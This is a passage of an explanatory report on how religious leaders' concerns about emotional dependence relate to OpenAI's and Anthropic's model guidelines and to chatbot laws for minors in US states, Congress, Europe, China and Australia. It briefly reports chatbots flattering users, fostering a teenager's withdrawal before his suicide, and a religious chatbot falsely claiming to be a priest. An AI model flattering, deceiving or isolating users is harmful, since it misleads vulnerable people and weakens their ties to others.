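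OpenAI's main change on dependence also came early. Throughout 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", but in October the company added a section on respecting users' ties to other people. The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, and it covers emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI made this a fixed rule, so users cannot override it.

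OpenAI had nonreligious reasons to add that section, though much of it resembles what a bishop might have written. By then the company was facing a lawsuit from the family of a teenager who had died by suicide, and it said it had consulted more than 170 mental-health experts on how ChatGPT handles distress and emotional reliance. Its meeting with religious leaders in New York came six months later.

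The next large revision, on 29 October 2026, came after the roundtable, but OpenAI's stated reason for it was unrelated to religion. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that smarter models take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not cover. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

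In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions line by line. He judges them similar in philosophy and in practice, but notes that OpenAI removed "kindness", cut back a section called "love humanity", and described such deletions as retiring style guidance. He thinks the cuts were a mistake. Clergy are also unlikely to have asked for them.

One new passage is still useful for counsel. OpenAI writes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and that ChatGPT can help her think again but should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. If a woman has drafted a furious message to her sister, ChatGPT could point out what she may regret and leave the choice to her, while most priests would go further and tell her to make peace. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering chatbots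 made people less willing to apologise, so a model that followed this guidance could do some good.

OpenAI also added guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories to infer what a user wants. This could help ChatGPT detect that someone is relying on it more and more. It could also make flattery worse, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found that models agreed with users more readily when they had a profile of them.

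None of the changes on dependence can be traced to a meeting with religious leaders, but those leaders may still have influenced these documents in ways that left no record. An engineer may have remembered a conversation with a priest while drafting a rule, or a company may have expected criticism from churches and written accordingly.

### Sincere and still without effect

Critics call some of this outreach "ethics washing", meaning that a company uses the moral seriousness of religion to improve its reputation. Anthropic had reason to seek support, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude, and allies of President Trump accused it of lobbying for excessive regulation. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic guest who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, told the Post that some of the Christians invited in March wondered at first whether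 the company was looking for political allies.

He concluded that the company was sincere. He told Scientific American that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretence and that the backlash would be hard to recover from. All four participants who spoke to the Post believed that Anthropic's researchers wanted outside help. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who leads an initiative on ethics and AI, said that a year earlier she would not have described Anthropic as a company that cares about religious ethics, but that this had changed.

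Sullivan told Fauria that Anthropic engaged with religion more rigorously than the other technology companies she had talked to. Its staff first explained their models in plain language, and the visitors then gave their views on questions from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. She praised the meetings as "pretty nerdy".

These witnesses attended the meetings and most of the critics did not, so their judgment of the staff's motives deserves weight. But they were also the company's guests. Hale reports that participants in the April meetings had dinner at an expensive San Francisco restaurant and went home with a handwritten note, a mug and a bound copy of the constitution. The theologian David Decosimo complained that Anthropic had been "wining & dining them to the max" under confidentiality agreements. Hale believes that Olah acted in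 good faith, but he is less impressed by how much the labs know about the Church. He writes that one man responsible for contact with Catholics did not know what an encyclical was and kept calling the pope Leo XII.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to judge whether executives are sincere. She would look instead at what the companies do and what their business model encourages. Olah similarly said at the Vatican that good intentions do not free a lab from its incentives. By Véliz's standard, there is little evidence of change. Green recalls that everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, but there was also "a question of what do we do with this information".

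Véliz also worries that religious language around AI can inspire a tribal mentality and give leaders more power to command obedience. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told CP24 that there is "some aspect of PR to it", but that companies are also recognising a moral obligation, if late, and some of their staff are asking earnest questions.

Rumman Chowdhury, US science envoy for AI under President Biden, calls the outreach a distraction at best, and at worst a way of diverting attention "from things that really matter". She thinks companies hoped to find universal ethical principles, discovered that there were none, and are now trying religion to handle the grey areas. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that such talks assume companies will build these systems, when people should first ask whether they want them.

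Shields replies that regulation "can't keep up" with AI and that religious leaders, with billions of followers, know how to look after people's moral safety. Her argument is weaker because the covenant binds no one. But religious leaders can support both a voluntary covenant and legislation. The American bishops approached lawmakers and technology leaders at the same time, and Leo XIV writes in paragraph 106 of the encyclical that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough without robust laws and independent oversight. Chowdhury's charge would apply to a church that joined a company's discussions and then stopped asking for rules.

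Anthropic may also have influenced the thinkers it consulted. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, a second purpose of Olah's meetings was to raise the possibility that AI is conscious. At the April dinner, Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, noticed that his hosts were "relating to it like a conscious being". The reporter interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part in Anthropic's efforts. Many had been sceptical that AI might have feelings, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded.

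So there is better evidence that the meetings changed the visitors' minds than that they changed how Claude treats lonely users. Religious leaders who come to think that a chatbot might be conscious would find it harder to tell a teenager, as Leo did in Rome, that there is nobody there. It isn't wrong to be open to machine consciousness, since the question is unsettled, but a company that sells conversations with a chatbot has an interest in how people answer it, even if its researchers raise it honestly.

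### Whose morality?

A company that did everything its religious advisers suggested would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". That might work for a question on which opinions differ by degree, such as how much of one's income to give away. It fails when Islamic jurists disagree about whether a divorce counts if the husband declared it in anger, because the woman is either married or not.

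Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, has a deeper objection. He told Fauria that people conventionally think of religion "as a rule book", from which a company could extract moral principles. Scholars have argued for decades that religion is inseparable from the messy ways believers live. The rule-book picture comes from faiths built around scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam, so a company that relied on it would favour those faiths and distort others. Buddhist teaching on craving, for example, is partly a discipline that people practise for years, and a model could recite the teaching perfectly without helping anyone to practise it.

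Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of "world religions", adds that European scholars originally drew the boundaries around Buddhism and Hinduism. Inviting one representative of each faith therefore looks more inclusive than it is. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, fears that AI will mix the traditions and make "sense of none of it". He says living traditions do learn from each other, but gradually and in their own way.

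Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview, and is asking how good character forms rather than collecting rules. This answers Keane's objection better than Altman's average does, because religions have long experience of forming character through example, habit and the company people keep. It still doesn't settle what Claude should do when two traditions would form different characters. A Southern Baptist and a Zen teacher might agree that Claude should be honest with a widow, but disagree about whether it should encourage her to pray.

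Leo XIV would not be satisfied even if companies solved this. In paragraph 107 he writes that "alignment" with human values is not enough unless people can openly debate the ethics built into AI and judge it by common standards of justice. Otherwise, he warns, the moral outlook of whoever controls AI will become its "invisible infrastructure". Making AI more moral does not suffice "if that morality is determined by a few". A chatbot that treated lonely people exactly as the pope wished would still fail this test if one company alone had decided how it should behave and could change that at any time.

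His appeal to developers in paragraph 111 is gentler. He compares innovation to a share in God's work of creation. He says that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity, so developers should build values into their work seriously, transparently and with responsibility towards the communities it affects. In paragraph 108 he says that communities and the organisations between the individual and the state must be able to contribute to judgment and oversight, not just receive decisions made elsewhere.

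Anthropic and OpenAI meet part of this standard, because anyone can read and criticise the documents they publish. The meetings fall further short, because the company chooses the guests, keeps much of the discussion confidential and decides alone what to do with the advice. Some secrecy is reasonable when unpublished research is involved, but that reason hardly applies to advice on how a chatbot should talk to the bereaved.

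OpenAI already publishes a list of the changes in each version of its Model Spec. A company that wanted to answer Leo could add to such a list what religious groups had asked for, which requests it had accepted and why it had refused the rest. A rabbi who had advised the company on grief, and the members of his congregation, could then see whether his advice had led to any changes.

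## Have lawmakers acted on what religious bodies ask?

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their own rules whenever they like, so several religious bodies have also asked governments for binding ones. Lawmakers have passed many binding rules for children and very few for adults. The laws alone don't show that religious bodies influenced them, since lawmakers could have had other reasons to act. Testimony, letters of support and sponsors' accounts of who helped them are better evidence, and they indicate that bereaved parents played a larger part than clergy.

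### What they ask for

In his January message, Leo XIV told national legislators and supranational regulators that "appropriate regulation can protect individuals from forming emotional attachments to chatbots". By "individuals" he presumably meant adults as well as children. In paragraph 142 of the encyclical, his requests are about minors. He calls for age limits, specific protections against online sexual exploitation, and laws that hold service providers accountable "rather than shifting the whole burden of control onto families".

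In June 2025, the American bishops sent Congress a letter on the ethics of AI, which The Tablet, a Catholic newspaper in Brooklyn, treats as the best guide to their position. Their more specific requests concern the internet in general. In the *Letter to the U.S. House of Representatives* (2026), Bishops Edward Burns and William Byrne, writing for the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), asked the House to restore a "duty of care" to a child-safety bill. This would require companies to design their products to prevent foreseeable harm to children. The bishops also asked Congress not to override stronger state laws. Neither request mentions chatbots, but the second matters a great deal for them because states have written most of the American rules on chatbots.

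The ERLC, the Southern Baptist Convention's policy agency, has endorsed a bill specifically about chatbots. Its statement, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026), thanked Senator Ted Cruz for "handing the reins of power back to parents". The bill would require a parent's consent before a child opens a chatbot account and would turn on safety settings by default. It would also limit how long a child can use the chatbot and how much the chatbot remembers.

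The ERLC and Pope Leo disagree about how much to leave to parents. The commission holds that parents, "not government or private companies", have the fundamental responsibility for raising children. Leo also gives parents the first place in education, but he thinks they cannot resist these businesses alone. If a father approves his 13-year-old's account without reading the settings, a consent law would let the child use a companion with default limits. An age limit of the kind Leo proposes would apply regardless of the father's approval.

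The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is not listed as an endorser of the CHATBOT Act or the stricter competing bill, the GUARD Act. In 2023, the World Council of Churches made the best-known request from a church body outside the United States, calling for regulation of AI as a whole.

### Sewell Setzer and his mother

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and withdrawn from the people around him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, arguing that they had released a dangerous product and let children use it.

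Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including one that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

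In September 2025, Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who introduced the GUARD Act the following month. She also campaigned for California's first law on companion chatbots. Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* quotes a parent who told legislators that such a law "can prevent deaths by suicide".

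Garcia, a campaigning mother, met Leo XIV late in 2025. The following January, he issued a message asking legislators to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots. The timing suggests that Garcia may have influenced the pope, as well as the pope influencing lawmakers. But his message doesn't mention her, and the Vatican had warned about simulated relationships before her case reached him.

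### What American states now require

New York acted first, when it included rules on AI companions in its state budget of May 2025. Companies must have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours during a long conversation that they are not talking to a person. California followed with a law that Governor Newsom's office (2025) announced on 13 October 2025. Companies there also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

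California went further in September 2026 with a law that will require developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Another law in the same package puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site.

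New York took a different approach in October 2026 and banned particular behaviours. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists 12 features that a chatbot may not have when the user is under 18. Several correspond closely to what worries clergy:

- suggesting that it is a human being, is alive or feels emotions;
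- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- flattering the user;
- asking about the user's feelings beyond what a direct reply requires;
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier;
- encouraging the user to keep the conversations secret or avoid other people.

The definition covers general assistants as well as companion apps. A company must check users' ages before offering these features to adults, and at least one of its methods must either require no government ID or keep the user anonymous. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

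Leo complained that chatbots are "excessively 'affectionate'" and always available. New York's law addresses the affection, at least for minors, but does not limit how many hours a teenager may talk to a chatbot.

Laws elsewhere are mostly milder. By July 2026, 12 states had passed a chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The typical law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and many restrict sexual content or require a response when a user mentions self-harm, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the American consumer group Public Citizen, listed 13 enacted measures on 23 June. It classed nine as protection against "extreme harms" and only Washington state's as full protection for minors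 against "manipulative features". Protection against manipulative features is closest to what Leo asked for, and until September most states had not addressed it.

Adults have even less protection from emotional attachment. A Virginia bill to curb emotional dependence among users of all ages passed the state's Senate in 2026, but legislators put it off until 2027. Leo concedes that simulated sympathy can sometimes help, so it isn't clear how strict a law for adults he would want. A rule that protected some users from becoming dependent could also deprive a housebound widow of a companion she is glad to have.

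### What Congress has done

The GUARD Act would ban companies from giving AI companions to minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional, and create criminal penalties when chatbots engage minors in sexual conversation or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents of dead and injured children watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Axios reported in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) that bereaved families had written to the leaders of two Senate committees before the vote.

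In late June the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote. Later that summer another Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, some on chatbots, setting up a clash with a package the House had already passed. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

By mid-November, senators were looking to use the annual defence bill to pass online safety legislation before the session ended. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the bill's amendments included a measure by Hawley and Richard Durbin to help victims of online child sexual abuse sue platforms. The measure is close to Leo's request for accountability but separate from the GUARD Act. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

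President Trump has warned states against regulating AI, but his administration asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. The Catholic bishops take the same position for their own reasons.

### Where religious bodies took part

Catholic dioceses in many American states run a joint policy office, usually called a Catholic conference. These offices took Pope Leo's words to legislators within weeks. On 27 March, two months after Leo published his sentence on emotional attachment, Hangge (2026) quoted it to a Minnesota Senate committee in *Written Testimony in Support of Protecting Minors*. The testimony supported a bill that would have limited chatbots that express or invite emotional attachment, nudge users to return for companionship, or praise them excessively. The Michigan Catholic Conference, in *MCC Supports Bills Limiting Children's Access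 to AI Chatbots; Social Media*, quoted the pope's passage on "affectionate" chatbots in support of a bill to keep harmful companion chatbots from minors.

| Measure | What happened to it | Religious part on record |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota S.F. 1857 | Legislators merged it into another bill, which failed | The Minnesota Catholic Conference testified for it and quoted Leo |
| Michigan SB 760 | Passed the state Senate in 2026 | The Michigan Catholic Conference supported it and quoted Leo |
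| Federal CHATBOT Act | Introduced in April 2026 | The Southern Baptists' ERLC endorsed it |
| Federal GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee | Christian advocacy groups and ministries endorsed it |
| New York S. 9051 | Signed in October 2026 | Its sponsor credited no religious body |

Even where the conferences took part, they were supporting existing bills. Legislators introduced the Minnesota and Michigan bills in 2025, before Leo wrote his message. The Minnesota bill dates from February of that year, before he became pope.

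The push for New York's law came from outside religious bodies. *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, published by the New York State Senate, credits the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, the non-profit that surveyed American teenagers about AI companions. At the signing, Governor Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died. Religious groups may also have written to legislators in Albany, but the sponsor's account does not mention them.

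*Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, lists more than 60 backers. They include the Family Research Council, an evangelical lobby group; Zoe Ministries of Delaware; Called2Freedom Ministries; and the Alliance to End Human Trafficking, which Catholic sisters founded. Neither the US bishops' conference nor the ERLC is on the list. Most of the backers are organisations that fight trafficking, sexual exploitation or pornography, and churches have worked with many of them for years. These organisations probably support the bill more because of sexual content than because of the theology of friendship.

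*Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), the announcement of the House version from Representative Foushee's office, quotes four outside groups, none of them a church. One sponsor, Blake Moore of Utah, is a Latter-day Saint, and he said children need "real-world interactions", much as his church's leaders do. Many parents with no religion would say the same, so his words are evidence only that he agrees with the leaders.

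Religious think tanks may have more effect than bishops because they give legislators bills that are already written. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington institute that draws on Jewish and Christian moral thought, wrote a model bill for states. *The SAFE CHAT Act Summary* (2025) proposes age checks for companion platforms, deletion of the data used for those checks, and enforcement by state attorneys general. The bill would also cancel any contract that a minor signed to open an account. That would presumably include private arbitration clauses, which Hawley complains keep families out of court.

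Technology companies also draft legislative text, and they have far more money to spend on it than religious bodies do. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they are trying to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt. A Catholic conference that sends one page of testimony has little influence by comparison.

### Rules in Europe, China and Australia

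The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit a person's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, companies have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Rome Call for AI Ethics contains a similar principle, but the European Commission's expert group had recommended the rule in 2019, a year before anyone signed the Call.

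In November 2025 the European Parliament asked for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution has no legal force. It came six months before Pope Leo asked for age limits in the encyclical, so it could not have been a response to his request.

Italy's data-protection authority used privacy law to order the maker of Replika to stop using Italians' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and to fine the company €5 million in 2025.

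China's proposals came closest to the pope's concerns. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or foster dependence. It also required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when someone threatens suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. Chinese officials are very unlikely to have taken these ideas from Rome, since the Communist Party supervises the country's recognised religions and the Holy See has no full diplomatic relations with Beijing.

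In Australia, industry associations wrote safety codes that cover companion chatbots, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registered them in September 2025. Since March 2026 the codes have required these chatbots to keep minors out of sexual conversations and away from material that encourages self-harm. A service that breaks them risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. The codes deal with harmful content, so a chatbot could still comply even if a lonely 14-year-old preferred it to her classmates.

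Governments with very different attitudes to religion have reached similar rules, which is a good reason to doubt that religious teaching was the main cause. Deaths like Setzer's and research on dependence would have been enough to worry lawmakers anywhere.

### Bishops, muftis and ambassadors

Some religious bodies have a formal place in government. Twenty-six Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords, where they can speak, propose amendments and vote. Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, served on the Lords committee on AI, which proposed in 2018 that citizens should have a right to education that helps them flourish "mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI. He was one of several members, so it is impossible to say how much of that wording was his. The bishops are a small minority in the chamber and usually need allies to change a bill.

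State fatwa bodies have more direct power over fewer people. If a Malaysian state gazetted a fatwa against AI partners, the fatwa would bind Muslims living there but not the company that made the partner. In Egypt, Dar al-Ifta advises the courts and the public but does not license software. So far, these bodies have ruled on AI fatwas and the Quran, but not on AI companionship.

Vatican diplomats have taken part in negotiating at least one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 after negotiations that included the Holy See and 10 other non-member states. Countries that ratify it must seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people are told when they are dealing with AI, and must take account of children's vulnerabilities. The Holy See's participation doesn't show that it supplied the idea of the disclosure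 duty, because the EU was writing the same duty into its own law at the time. Pope Francis had also asked for a binding global treaty on AI in his peace message for 2024, but governments have not agreed one.

The European Union's founding treaties oblige it to hold a regular dialogue with churches and, on the same terms, with non-religious philosophical organisations. Catholic bishops and humanists can therefore both put their case on AI companions to officials in Brussels.

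### Objections to the laws

Critics of the American laws worry mainly about free speech and vagueness. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill tramples free speech, copies the worst features of existing age checks and cuts parents out. It adds that AI companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. The ERLC prefers the CHATBOT Act for a reason similar to ITIF's point about parents. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, objects in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) that this bill imposes a single model of parenting.

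CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto New York's bill, saying its vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people. It wanted the rules to apply only to children under 13. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, doesn't oppose the law in the same way, but she told LaCasse it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

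The text partly supports them. A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to nuts could get a recipe with almonds on Wednesday, because the chatbot is not allowed to use health information more than 12 hours old. The same rule would stop it from recalling that she had sounded desperate the day before. The attorney general can write regulations to clarify the law, but a company that fears a $25,000 penalty may make its chatbot terse with every teenager.

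Courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Judge Conway refused to treat it as protected at the start of Garcia's case, and the case settled before a higher court could review her reasoning. If judges decide that it is protected, laws that single out flattery or opinions will be much harder to defend than laws on age checks or suicide procedures.

Another objection is that governments should not turn religious teaching into law. This objection is weak in American constitutional law. The Supreme Court held in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), a case about abortion funding, that a law is not invalid merely because it coincides with the beliefs of a religion. The Catholic conferences have also given reasons that anyone can evaluate. Hangge's testimony cites a report in Psychiatric Times as evidence of harm to children before it cites the pope. The objection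 would be stronger against a ban on romantic chatbots for adults if the ban's supporters argued only that such attachments offend God's plan for marriage.

### When the chatbot is religious

New York's legislators exempted customer service bots, some research tools and software for companies' own staff, but not religious chatbots. Catholic Answers' chatbot Father Justin, which told users it was a real priest, would have broken the rules against posing as human and as an authority figure if it had talked to a 16-year-old. An avatar that speaks to a 16-year-old as Krishna would probably break at least one of these rules, since the law covers fictional characters that seem alive or appear to have emotions, but a court would have to decide whether a god counts as a fictional character.

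Even a cautious religious chatbot might have trouble. If a boy asks one for prayers after his grandfather's death and it asks how he has been coping, as a youth minister would, the question may go beyond a direct response to what he wrote. The exemption for research tools would cover only chatbots that cannot discuss anything else, so it might apply to a search tool strictly limited to Church documents but not to Ansari, the Islamic chatbot that can discuss almost any subject.

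A religious body could challenge the law as a restriction on religious exercise. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has applied its strictest test to laws that treat comparable secular activities better than religious ones, and a church could point to the law's exemptions for business. New York could reply that a bot that tracks parcels is not comparable to one that advises a grieving child.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by having their chatbots act like reference works with users under 18. The chatbots would quote sources, avoid claiming to have feelings or hold religious office, and tell a troubled teenager to talk to a parent or a member of the clergy. The Vatican, Dar al-Ifta and the Southern Baptists have already asked for something close to this from AI.
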